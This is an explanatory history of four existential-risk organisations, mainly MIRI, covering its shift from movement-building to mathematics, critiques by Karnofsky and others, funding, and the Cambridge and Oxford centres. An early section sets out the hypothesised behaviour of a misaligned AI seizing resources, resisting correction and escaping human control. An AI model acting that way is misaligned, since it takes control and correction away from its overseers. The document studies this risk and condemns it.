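# Public advocacy and technical research in the early existential-risk organisations

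## The four organisations and the kinds of work they did

Four organisations in the United States and Britain, founded between 2000 and 2014, studied the danger of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in California, was called the Singularity Institute until January 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of the University of Oxford and closed in 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is part of the University of Cambridge, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

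All four organisations started small. FHI in its first years had three salaried researchers besides its director, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a history by a member of its staff. MIRI had five full-time employees at the end of 2013, only one of them a researcher, according to its *2013 in Review*. Each group therefore had to decide how to divide its effort among warning people, influencing governments and doing research. Their choices differed and changed over time. MIRI switched from building a movement to doing mathematics in 2013, and in 2023 it put advocacy above research.

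### The claim they shared

The organisations shared a claim about what very capable AI could do. People may one day build AI systems that outperform humans at science, engineering, planning and persuasion. Such a system would pursue whatever goals resulted from how it was built, and greater intelligence would not by itself make those goals humane (MIRI's writers call this the orthogonality thesis). Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a system with the wrong goals would have reason to seize resources and resist correction, a tendency MIRI calls convergent instrumental values. If the system were also more capable than the people trying to stop it, they might permanently lose control of it, and human extinction could follow even if nobody wanted it.

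This claim is about what could happen, and it gives no date or probability. Even within the groups, many questions remained open. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists the arrival date of advanced AI, the speed of its later improvement and the strength of those instrumental tendencies as questions on which it was hard to find solid evidence without a lot of work. The groups also studied dangers other than AI. CSER's *About us* refers to emerging technologies and the impacts of human activity in general. According to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), the panel at FLI's launch discussed personal genetics as well as AI.

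Around 2000 this was a fringe view, and people discussed it mostly on mailing lists for transhumanists, who hope to overcome the limits of human biology through technology. The AI programs of the day were each good at one narrow task and gave outsiders little cause for alarm. Even MIRI came to this view later. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its founders set out in July 2000 to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder and for years the only researcher, realised some time between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

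Universities had no obvious place for the subject either. Sandberg recalls that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI began with none of these. The argument also has several steps, and a listener can doubt any of them. MIRI (2013) observed that work on AI strategy depends on assumptions that other researchers may not share, such as the orthogonality thesis. According to the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, when Yudkowsky put the basic arguments to people who liked to think about future technology, their replies resembled free association. After CSER was founded in 2012, the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* still called the threat of extinction from new technology a "comparatively new idea".

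### Five kinds of work

The groups used words such as "outreach" and "research" loosely, so it helps to ask whom a group wanted to reach with each activity, what result it wanted, and how it would have known that it had failed.

Publicity is the effort to make the general public or the press aware of a risk. Its most obvious failure is to attract no attention. In 2013 MIRI held two events in the San Francisco Bay Area, which drew about 65 and 75 people, most of them close friends of the organisation. It invited several major journalists to each, but neither event led to a major press story. Publicity can also fail by attracting attention that has no further effect, which is harder to detect. Traffic to MIRI's website roughly doubled that year, from 14,843 to 28,613 visitors a month, but MIRI could not tell how much this helped its long-term goals.

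Policy advocacy addresses a narrower audience of officials, legislators and diplomats, and seeks a particular measure from a government or an international body. It includes lobbying, which means attempting to influence specific legislation and which US tax law limits for charities. It is easy to see whether a measure passes, but hard to tell how much the advocacy contributed. For example, FLI's own timeline, *Our history*, records that the institute mobilised 3,700 scientists in 100 countries in support of the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which states adopted at the United Nations in July 2017, but the scientists' share in that result is hard to determine.

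Field-building brings researchers, money and institutions to a new subject. Sandberg describes the steps as convincing practitioners that the topic deserves study, demonstrating that progress is possible, developing research agendas, establishing organisations and, if all goes well, helping to direct funding and interest to the field. Field-building can attract people and still fail, because they may go on to work on something else. MIRI's 2013 workshops brought in 35 researchers and identified two people to hire, but MIRI admitted that the workshops led to less independent work on its problems than it had hoped.

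Strategy research is the study of how AI may develop and what people can do about it, as distinct from work on the systems themselves. It is meant for people who must choose priorities, including other researchers, donors and the organisations' own directors, and it succeeds if it changes an estimate or a plan. By that standard progress was slow. MIRI warned that ten doctoral theses' worth of work might go into a single "2:1 Bayesian update" on an important question. Such an update comes from evidence that is twice as probable under one hypothesis as under its rival. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would then give the favoured hypothesis a probability of only two in three.

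Technical research is mathematical or engineering work on making AI systems do what their makers intend. People also call it alignment research, and MIRI called it Friendly AI research in its early papers. MIRI divided the open questions into philosophy problems that nobody yet knew how to state precisely, such as how to extrapolate human values, and mathematics problems that anyone with the right training could work on.

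One of the mathematics problems was the "Löbian obstacle", which concerns how an AI system that rewrites its own code could have grounds for trusting the new version. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a consistent proof system of the usual kind cannot prove as a general rule that whatever it proves is true. An AI system that reasons by formal proof therefore cannot directly justify trusting a successor that relies on the same proofs. Work on such a problem can fail visibly, when no solution appears, but it can also produce a correct theorem that has no bearing on the AI systems people go on to build. The second failure is more worrying because other mathematicians cannot catch it by checking the proof. MIRI saw a similar danger in treating its problems as ordinary mathematics, since people could work all day on something very close to the real question and contribute nothing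 to it.

### Where the definitions strain

MIRI also had a category called expository research, for papers that explain completed work. It counted as research because explaining something clearly takes study. But MIRI said these papers had been useful mainly because thousands of visitors read them on its website and staff sent them to dozens of interested contacts each month. Few people found them in journals or academic books. Judged by who read it, much of this research was closer to publicity or recruitment.

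A popular book by a researcher is harder to classify. Nick Bostrom, FHI's founder, began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest until it became *Superintelligence* (2014). The content is strategy research. Before publication, MIRI planned to help promote it and filed that effort under "outreach to researchers" because MIRI considered the book a scholarly monograph. It then became a bestseller and reached far more people than the researchers MIRI had in mind. MIRI had classed its launch event for another book about AI risk, James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, as direct outreach to the public. The two books covered much the same danger, but MIRI classified its promotion of them differently because it had different readers in mind. It makes sense to classify such work by its intended audience and record its actual effect separately. By that rule, promoting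 *Superintelligence* was field-building that also had a large effect as publicity.

Field-building also included fiction. Yudkowsky wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel about clear thinking, while on MIRI's payroll, and MIRI gave more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters to schools, universities and companies. MIRI called this "indirect outreach" because it introduced readers to ideas about reasoning before they encountered the argument about AI. When MIRI's director asked new donors and researchers how they had first come across the organisation, the novel was the most common answer. This is only suggestive evidence, since he asked only people who had already become involved with MIRI.

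The request in an open letter determines what kind of work it is, even though open letters look like publicity and the press treats them as news. The letter from FLI's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico set out promising directions for research. Its success depended on whether AI researchers took up the work, which makes it field-building. In FLI's letter of June 2020, the signatories urged the European Commission to consider the future capabilities of AI when preparing regulation and to stand firm against industry lobbying. That letter was policy advocacy, even though many of its more than 120 signatories were also AI researchers.

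The last case is a research agenda for civil servants. Suppose a university centre sends a ministry a list of open questions about how governments could monitor AI development, and officials commission the studies but adopt no measure. If the centre's researchers would not consider that a failure, the agenda is strategy research, with some field-building in the choice of reader. If they would, because the questions all lead towards a licensing law they already favour, it is policy advocacy in a scholarly format. An outsider may be unable to tell which it is, and the researchers may not have decided themselves. FHI faced this kind of pull towards policy from the start. The Oxford Martin School, the body within the university that first funded it, wanted research with an answer to the question "so what?", and Sandberg says that the school gladly supported policy outreach when the research had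 one.

Work on policy was not always advocacy. In 2013 MIRI published a preliminary study of how well policy-makers would handle advanced AI, and the study's purpose was to test MIRI's own assumptions.

### How the four began

The founding dates of CSER and FLI need some care. CSER became public in November 2012, when it drew wide press coverage, but for some time it existed largely in name. *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) describes a network of worried people from various backgrounds, with no physical centre yet and a research programme planned for that summer. The *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* gives March 2014 as FLI's founding date, while the institute itself gives May 2014, the month of its launch at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Volunteers ran FLI at first, under the co-founder Victoria Krakovna, according to Future of Life Institute's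 *About us*. Its early funding is the least well documented of the four organisations. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* mentions a wide range of individual donors, and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* records that the foundation gave $100,000 for general support in March 2016.

| | MIRI | FHI | CSER | FLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | July 2000 | 2005 | 2012 | March or May 2014 |
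| Founders | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins | Nick Bostrom | Huw Price (philosopher), Martin Rees (astronomer), Jaan Tallinn (co-founder of Skype) | Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Victoria Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark |
| Legal home | Independent US charity, tax-exempt from 2001 | University of Oxford | University of Cambridge | Independent US non-profit |
| First money | Public donations from April 2001; the investor Peter Thiel backed a $100,000 matching drive in 2005–06 | James Martin, through the Oxford Martin School | Jaan Tallinn | Individual donors |
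| Main audience in the first five years | Transhumanists and programmers, mostly online | Academics; also blog readers and insurers | Academics, the press and the public | AI researchers; from 2017 also diplomats and the public |
| Main output in the first five years | *Creating Friendly AI* (2001); a programming language, cancelled in 2003; *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) | 40 journal papers by July 2007; a book and a conference on global catastrophic risks (2008) | Lectures and workshops; a sister centre on the future of intelligence (2016) | Puerto Rico conference, open letter and research grants (2015); Asilomar AI Principles and the film *Slaughterbots* (2017) |
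| Main source | *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* | Sandberg | University of Cambridge | Future of Life Institute |

By mid-2014, MIRI saw a rough division of labour among the groups. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), it planned to leave most public outreach to FHI, CSER, FLI and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and most strategy research to FHI, while putting more of its own effort into technical research. The division was not strict, since FHI had hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012, and MIRI kept paying for Yudkowsky's novel.

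## The case for research first: MIRI from 2000 to 2020

In 2014 MIRI proposed to leave most public outreach, its own main activity for much of the previous decade, to other groups. Its founders had originally intended it to design an AI. *The Plan to Singularity*, which predates MIRI, explained how people could reach the Singularity, the point at which machines would surpass human intelligence and go on improving themselves. According to a later note on the paper, the intention after July 2000 was for a private research team to design a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own code. By about 2003, Yudkowsky had realised that such a program might not follow human morality. The project continued, but the AI now had to be "Friendly", with goals that reasonably matched what humans want, and nobody knew how to specify such goals.

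### Building a movement, 2006 to 2012

Working that out would take researchers and money. MIRI had little of either, and from about 2006 it concentrated on finding them. According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Michael Vassar, who led MIRI until late 2011, began gathering supporters in New York in 2006 and 2007, and several of them later joined the staff. MIRI also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and a website, LessWrong, where people discussed rationality, probability and decision theory. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) put attendance at the Summit at about 1,000 and LessWrong's traffic at more than 100,000 visitors a month.

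The Summit helped MIRI by drawing coverage from *Time*, *The New York Times* and other national media, and by 2011 it was starting to make a profit. The philosopher David Chalmers spoke there and later published on the Summit's subject, which brought it to other philosophers. Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded CSER and FLI, told the charity evaluator GiveWell in an interview that the Summit was a valuable venue for spreading these ideas (GiveWell, 2011). The Summit also played a part in the early funding of the AI company DeepMind.

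It is less clear how many people left the Summit worried. MIRI advertised it as covering both the opportunities and the risks of advanced technology, and some of MIRI's best-known supporters did not obviously share its fears. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, watched the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil speak at Summits and got the impression that both disagreed with MIRI. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on transparency and strong institutions. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) suggested that the two men might support MIRI more because they liked the Summit, or ambitious technology in general, than because they valued MIRI's research. If so, the Summit had brought in money and famous names without winning agreement on MIRI's central point.

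### The strategic plan of August 2011

By 2011 MIRI's leaders wanted to move towards research. The first "core strategy" in the plan was to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, and MIRI proposed to hand its rationality training to a separate organisation to concentrate on this work. The top priorities for 2011–2012 were more modest: public-facing research, outreach (together with education and fundraising), a better-run organisation, and the Summit. Even the research was partly outreach, since MIRI expected publications to raise its credibility and help attract donors and researchers.

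MIRI's spending plans show its real priorities. If donations stayed level, the Summit would keep growing, Yudkowsky would finish his popular books on rationality before returning to Friendly AI, and four to eight more people would join as research associates. MIRI would hire two more full-time researchers only if donations rose by $500,000 and stayed there, an increase nearly as large as its whole 2009 budget of about $541,000.

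Luke Muehlhauser's *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012) goes through the goals one by one. Muehlhauser had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was running MIRI by about the end of that year. He reported that MIRI had met all five of its goals for LessWrong, added half a dozen research associates and hired nearly a dozen remote researchers. He thought its most impressive achievement was launching the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which took over the rationality training. But Yudkowsky's books were on hold, and MIRI had done little to estimate the level of risk from AI. Another goal was to use its researchers to solve open problems in Friendly AI, but Muehlhauser wrote that he had never planned to be doing that by the end of 2012. Overall, he thought MIRI was a bit behind where he had hoped, largely because CFAR had taken so much effort.

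In January 2013 MIRI claimed success on all four priorities. It had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined, although delays had pushed some of them into 2013, and it had raised more money than in any earlier year. Most of these achievements are things MIRI produced or organised, and they do not show whether anyone had changed their mind about AI. MIRI had hardly begun on the goal closest to its stated purpose. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that MIRI's supporters were anxious to see it shift from movement-building to Friendly AI research, and that he had been fighting for the same shift since he took charge.

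### Karnofsky's critique and the reply

Karnofsky made the most detailed outside criticism of MIRI's mix of work. He had written in a blog post (GiveWell 2010) that AI's enormous risks and benefits deserved serious discussion, but that MIRI was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate MIRI, and in May 2012 he explained his reasons at length on LessWrong, where MIRI's supporters would see them.

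One of Karnofsky's complaints was that MIRI's activities did not match its goals. MIRI sought to build a Friendly AI, or at least to develop theory that others could use to build one, yet its staff seemed to spend most of their time writing LessWrong posts and running rationality training, and Yudkowsky appeared to be concentrating on popular books. Karnofsky thought that this work neither advanced the theory nor reached the people most likely to build advanced AI. He allowed that better reasoning among the public might eventually bring MIRI more and better support. But if that was the plan, MIRI needed evidence that its own people reasoned unusually well, and he had seen none.

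He also criticised MIRI's outreach. Raising awareness was one of its major goals, but he thought it had never made its case clearly or won the endorsements that such a case should attract when well argued. He complained, too, that MIRI had committed itself to few measurable goals, and he considered "Publish more papers" too vague.

Karnofsky doubted the research too. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He also thought that an AI carefully designed to be Friendly would still end in catastrophe more than 90 per cent of the time, because its makers would be relying on a complex theory that they had never tested by experiment. He preferred "tool" AI to "agent" AI. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and displays it so that a person can decide what to do,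 while an agent carries out the best action itself. Karnofsky believed that developers could build very capable AI as a tool, and that it could then help people with the problem of Friendliness, making MIRI's earlier theory unnecessary. If someone rushed to launch an agent to gain power, he thought the right response would be security measures, and that more theory or awareness would not help.

Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed with much of it. In a comment that Karnofsky printed, he said the complaints were either correct, especially about MIRI's past competence as an organisation, or incorrect but not yet answered by MIRI in clear writing. In his full reply, Muehlhauser defended MIRI's mix of work. He argued that a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough people who cared about the problem to include some exceptional mathematicians. MIRI had neither,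 he said, so it had to build a movement first. On the point about tools, Yudkowsky replied that tool AI would have hidden dangers of its own, and that people would need specialists in Friendly AI whichever kind of AI they built.

The explanation from sequence is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with what MIRI did next. When MIRI switched to mathematics in 2013, it did not have a few million dollars a year. It still had only one full-time researcher at the end of that year, and in 2014 it called $1.7 million a "stretch" goal for the year's fundraising. By Muehlhauser's standard, the movement was unfinished. But MIRI had found a cheaper way to begin, with workshops for visiting mathematicians at about $5,000 each.

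### The sale of the Summit and a new name

Singularity University, a separate organisation with a similar name, approached MIRI in late 2011 about acquiring the Summit, MIRI's most visible piece of publicity. The sale closed in December 2012, and MIRI put most of the proceeds into a special fund for Friendly AI researchers.

The sale also led to the change of name, which MIRI agreed to because the buyer wanted to avoid confusion between two "Singularity" brands. In MIRI's market research, researchers said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or partisan, so MIRI chose a general one that resembled the names of university institutes. The new website featured MIRI's research and research advisers on its front page, and MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* presented the design as a sign of the shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

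### The argument of 2013

Muehlhauser and his colleagues spent dozens of hours on strategy between January and March 2013, with advice from more than 20 people outside MIRI. In April, MIRI announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and make the mathematics of Friendly AI its research priority. It argued that more outreach might not add much, and that FHI and CSER were better placed to do it because they had the prestige of Oxford and Cambridge. MIRI saw its own comparative advantage in Friendly AI research. It also argued that mathematics wins academic attention more easily than strategy research does, and that this attention would bring in able people, some of whom would then help with the rest of the problem.

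The last step is clearest in *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Open Philanthropy's record of a discussion between MIRI's leaders and three critics. Muehlhauser said that technical problems attracted the cleverest people more easily than strategy did, and that he wanted those people to think about strategy too. He was already inviting workshop participants to join a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

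Yudkowsky had a simpler reason for doing research, which was that civilisation was not dealing with the problem and he thought MIRI should "just go do it". He had never had much hope of approaching some AI project 30 years later, shortly before it destroyed the world, with results that would make its system safe. He wanted to gather people to do research, and did not expect their main contribution to be influencing others. The two men could therefore agree on doing mathematics while expecting different things from it. Much of Muehlhauser's case depended on academics paying attention to the results, while Yudkowsky's required only that the results be useful.

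### Leaving the outreach to others

At first, events supported the claim that others could do the outreach. CSER's launch in November 2012 had drawn the kind of press coverage that MIRI found hard to get. By June 2014, MIRI believed that FHI, CSER and FLI had achieved substantial success with the public, partly through their university connections and impressive advisory boards. MIRI had also heard that, after this publicity and Stuart Russell's conference talks, AI researchers were beginning to ask what they and their students could do. They wanted to see a technical agenda, and MIRI was writing one.

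That report was second-hand, and it came from an organisation that was pleased to hear it. It is still a better argument for research than any MIRI had offered a year earlier, because it gives publicity and research different roles in one process. Publicity made researchers curious, and they then needed problems to work on. But this also means MIRI's research depended on other people's publicity. If FHI or FLI had stopped, or had told the public something different about AI, MIRI would have had little influence over the result.

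MIRI's other claim, that more outreach might add little, was harder to check because MIRI had no good measure of what its earlier outreach had achieved. It therefore could not say how much it was giving up.

### Comparative advantage

In economics, comparative advantage depends on what each party gives up to produce something. Suppose MIRI could produce either two good theorems or four successful public events in a year, while a university centre could produce one theorem or one event. MIRI is better at both, but it gives up two events for each theorem, while the centre gives up only one, so the centre should do the theorems and MIRI the events. Showing that MIRI was the best at mathematics is therefore not enough to show that it should do mathematics.

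MIRI's evidence was mostly of that insufficient kind. It said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to develop the technical side of Friendly AI theory and that its workshops had made it a hub for the subject. Both claims are plausible, though very few people were working on the subject in 2013. MIRI compared its outreach with that of the universities and rightly judged itself weaker on prestige, but it left out the kind of outreach it had done unusually well. LessWrong had a large readership, and new donors and researchers often came to MIRI through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. An Oxford research institute would have struggled to produce either. Yudkowsky was the main author of both the theory and the popular writing, so every month he spent on mathematics significantly reduced MIRI's outreach.

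MIRI never fully acted on the argument. It went on paying for the novel, and its plans for 2014 included a book edition of Yudkowsky's LessWrong essays, on the grounds that the people who had contributed most to Friendly AI research had read them. Much the same writing that had counted as movement-building under the old strategy now counted as recruitment.

### The first theorem

The claim about academic attention rested on one case. In November 2012 Paul Christiano, a visiting researcher from the University of California, Berkeley, brought an idea to what MIRI later called its first research workshop. He and the other three participants, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz, spent a week proving that one version after another could not work, until they had one that looked as though it might. The resulting paper, *Definability of "Truth" in Probabilistic Logic*, described what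 MIRI (2013) called a "loophole" in a famous theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski.

Tarski's theorem shows that a formal language rich enough to talk about its own sentences cannot contain a formula that picks out exactly the true ones. If it did, one could write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is false", which would be true exactly when it was false.

Christiano's idea was to replace truth with probability. Suppose a system assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ in a language that includes a symbol for P. Suppose also that the system has accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, in the sense that whenever P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, it assigns probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b".

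Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1/2". If P(G) were below 1/2, the system would be certain of that and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. If P(G) were above 1/2, the system would be certain of that instead, so P(G) would be 0, also a contradiction. That leaves exactly 1/2, which causes no contradiction. Any open interval around 1/2 contains numbers on both sides, so the system can be certain that P(G) is extremely close to 1/2 without being certain whether it is below. The system can be certain of its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly. The paper uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that a consistent assignment of this kind exists.

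MIRI hoped this result would help with the Löbian obstacle, the problem of how an AI system that reasons by proof could trust a rewritten version of itself. It presented the result as a possible route to a solution, and researchers set out to test that idea at the next workshop.

Several professional mathematicians read and commented on the draft within hours of its appearance in March 2013, including Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. This was a remarkably quick response to work from a small charity with no university behind it. The episode supports the claim that good mathematicians will look at a clearly stated problem from an unfamiliar source, but it is a single case, and many logicians would find the theorem interesting for its own sake.

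It also gives little support to the claim that attention would lead to help. MIRI itself pointed out that a mathematician could enjoy one of its problems without thinking it socially important. This is why people who would ignore an argument about strategy will still read the mathematics, which doesn't require them to accept any claim about AI first. But someone who reads a paper for the logic has no particular reason to take an interest in extinction risk afterwards.

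### The workshops and the papers of 2013

MIRI used the workshops to test whether interested mathematicians would go on to contribute. The second, in April 2013, brought together Yudkowsky and 11 visiting researchers from North America and Europe. MIRI had expected any mathematician with the right background to understand a clearly stated problem very quickly, but after a year it found that newcomers had difficulty contributing and needed better tutorials and more time to think about the problems. From May 2014 it held workshops mostly or solely for "veterans". The programme did recruit people, though slowly. MIRI's two new researchers of 2014 had both come through the workshops.

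The year produced some results. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* dealt with the Löbian obstacle. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* concerned programs that can read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. In June 2014 MIRI wrote that it had made progress on many fronts, that more researchers could make much more, and that it had "tested and validated" its new focus. The first two claims are about how easily the work could progress. They do not show that it mattered for the AI systems people would build, so "validated" was too strong.

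Strategy research also did better in these years than MIRI's argument implied. MIRI published 16 interviews with experts in the second half of 2013. Its work on strategy and explanation that year also included eight papers, two still under consideration at journals, and four chapters, written in 2011 and 2012, in an academic book. MIRI also spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of *Superintelligence*, which reached a far larger audience than any of MIRI's theorems. MIRI had been right that strategy papers are hard to publish in academic journals, since the subject crosses disciplines and is bound to be speculative, but it had underrated what a long and careful book by an Oxford philosopher could achieve.

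### Should strategy have come first?

One objection to the 2013 decision is that choosing the right mathematics requires first answering some strategic questions, such as who will build advanced AI, how soon, and by what methods. For example, a theorem about AI systems that reason by formal proof is worth much more if future systems will work that way.

MIRI answered that very few people could do valuable strategy research, that newcomers found it hard to catch up because so much of the existing analysis was unwritten, and that money could not easily buy more of it. Muehlhauser added that some strategic insights would come only from trying to solve the technical problems, such as how many possible AI designs are close to a Friendly one but would produce something worse than extinction. MIRI's practical argument is reasonable, since an organisation with one researcher cannot wait for a field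 in which years of work might only modestly shift the odds on a single question. Muehlhauser's argument got little support from the first year, since the lessons that MIRI reported from its workshops in mid-2014 were mostly about how to run workshops.

In the conversation with the critics, Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". A team that cared about safety from the beginning would choose a very different design. MIRI's research was meant for that team, even though by MIRI's own account it would be taking a slower route. The research could help only if the careful team overtook the others or the others became careful too. Yudkowsky accepted that the successful project would need a level of concern "way, way beyond" what he saw in AI projects at the time, and mathematics alone was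 unlikely to produce it.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher and one of the three critics, described a sliding scale between technical work and outreach. The more technical work safety researchers do, the later in development their results can go into a system. If developers are willing to design for safety from the start, less technical work is necessary, but someone has to do much more outreach to make them willing. On this view, MIRI had chosen the end of the scale that relied most on persuasion just as it was withdrawing from persuasion. MIRI's best defence was that FHI, CSER, FLI and Russell would do the persuading. But their audience also had to accept MIRI's view that safety must shape the whole design, and Steinhardt was unconvinced of that after talking to MIRI directly.

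Steinhardt also doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem. The third critic was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He asked why an AI should be dangerous just because it contained a learned component, such as a vision system, that nobody could fully understand. Yudkowsky replied that he would accept most such components inside a Friendly AI. He worried about the overall design, because he doubted that anyone could add Friendliness to a large system after building it from such parts.

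### Outside assessments

Karnofsky's later work gives the best outside evidence on MIRI's research. GiveWell's broader grant-making became Open Philanthropy, which he led. In August 2016 (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2016), it awarded MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) called its largest grant to date. By then MIRI's mathematical work was called "agent foundations", the study of idealised reasoning agents.

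Open Philanthropy made the grant "despite our strong reservations" about the research. It found MIRI's work hard to evaluate, so it arranged reviews of five papers or results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) records that its technical advisers thought agent foundations had limited potential to reduce the risks compared with other lines of research. They agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. That condition raises the strategic question that MIRI had postponed in 2013. Developers have since built all of the most capable AI systems with deep learning, so the advisers' doubt looks well placed, though the theory could still prove useful.

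Open Philanthropy gave the money anyway because it thought MIRI's research might improve, and because it credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI with human values early on and increasing the supply of people working on it. Both are achievements in field-building, and MIRI owed much of that success to the movement-building years. Karnofsky had been wrong, or at least too pessimistic, to think in 2012 that this work was reaching nobody who mattered.

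Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced a further $3.75 million over three years, and repeated that the 2016 grant had been small because the funder was unconvinced by the research approach and could not easily judge its technical quality. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) added $2,652,500 over two years. A large and sceptical funder was therefore willing to pay more than $1 million a year for research, which supports the 2013 decision. It is weaker evidence that the mathematics was valuable, since a funder may have other reasons to give and still doubt the work itself.

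### The engineering years and the verdict of 2020

In 2017, which MIRI called a "big transitional year", it changed direction again and started new lines of research that relied much more on hands-on programming. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) explains that agent foundations would continue alongside the new work, and that the change followed a revision of MIRI's views about the wider strategic situation. This gives some support to the people who had wanted strategy settled first, because the research MIRI thought worth doing changed when its strategic views did.

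The new programme had far more money than the workshops of 2013. MIRI expected to spend between $6.4 million and $7.4 million in 2020, roughly four times its fundraising goal for 2014. Yet *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research that MIRI's leaders had been most excited about. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI would scale the work back and look for approaches more likely to succeed. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* also quotes Nate Soares, by then executive director, who wrote that the research had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

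Soares was judging the directions that MIRI began in 2017, not agent foundations. The same update listed work in that tradition, such as Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames*, among the most interesting research MIRI had published that year. His verdict therefore cannot settle whether MIRI was right to choose mathematics in 2013, and it is even weaker evidence about how MIRI would have fared had it stayed with outreach.

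MIRI had believed since 2014 that its main constraint was a shortage of researchers and money. It then obtained much more money, put it into the research its leaders thought most promising, and by their own account got little for it. This counts against that belief. The difficulty lay in the problem itself or in MIRI's approach to it.

The engineering work had also lost some of the benefits that MIRI had promised in 2013. MIRI kept most of it unpublished, so outside mathematicians, including Fields medallists, could not comment on those results. Muehlhauser's case for research had relied on academic attention to draw in able people, while Yudkowsky's had required only that the research succeed. After 2017 MIRI depended almost entirely on Yudkowsky's case, so when the research failed, MIRI had little else to show for it. Because of the secrecy, outsiders also could not check whether Soares's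 judgement was too harsh or too kind.

Some people at MIRI still defend the choices. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to how others discuss agency in AI. The employee also called a research push in 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", even though it had produced essentially nothing. Critics should judge the decision of 2013 by what MIRI could have known then rather than by its results, but several of the main doubts were already known. Karnofsky had warned in 2012 that theory without experiment would probably be irrelevant, and Steinhardt had pointed out how much the plan relied on persuading developers.

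Karnofsky had also asked for goals by which people could measure MIRI. MIRI did not specify, in its 2013 strategy or its 2014 update, any result or date that would have led it to conclude that research was the wrong priority. When it did reach a conclusion in December 2020, it relied on how much hope its two leaders had left. MIRI did not put advocacy first until 2023.

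## Scholarship as a way to persuade: the Oxford and Cambridge centres

When MIRI turned to mathematics in 2013, it expected FHI and CSER to reach the public more easily because they had the backing of Oxford and Cambridge. FHI published academic work for nine years before Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the institute famous in 2014. By contrast, CSER's founders presented their centre to the press in November 2012, before it had premises, long-term funding or a research team.

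### What a university's name adds

Few people who hear the argument that AI could cause human extinction can check it, but they can find out who is making it. A professor at an old university has satisfied appointment panels and journal referees, and the university has a reputation to lose. A listener can therefore treat the professor's interest as some evidence that the subject is not silly. This evidence is weak, because the panels and referees were judging other work, but it may be enough to get the listener to consider the argument.

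In the University of Cambridge's launch announcement, Huw Price, the philosopher among CSER's founders, said openly that he wanted Cambridge to give the risks "prominence and academic respectability". He conceded that some of the ideas could seem like science fiction, but thought that if the risks were real, it would be "an additional danger" for that impression to keep them out of serious investigation. The founders had been equally open a few months earlier, in a statement that appears in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012). They proposed to use a small fraction of Cambridge's intellectual resources, and of its scientific reputation, to help humanity survive.

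Price was describing a vicious circle in which able researchers avoid an embarrassing subject, so little good work appears on it, which makes it look more embarrassing. A famous university can break the circle by making the subject respectable before anyone has shown that the risk is large. But it could also make a bad idea respectable, so evidence that AI is dangerous can come only from later research, not from that respectability.

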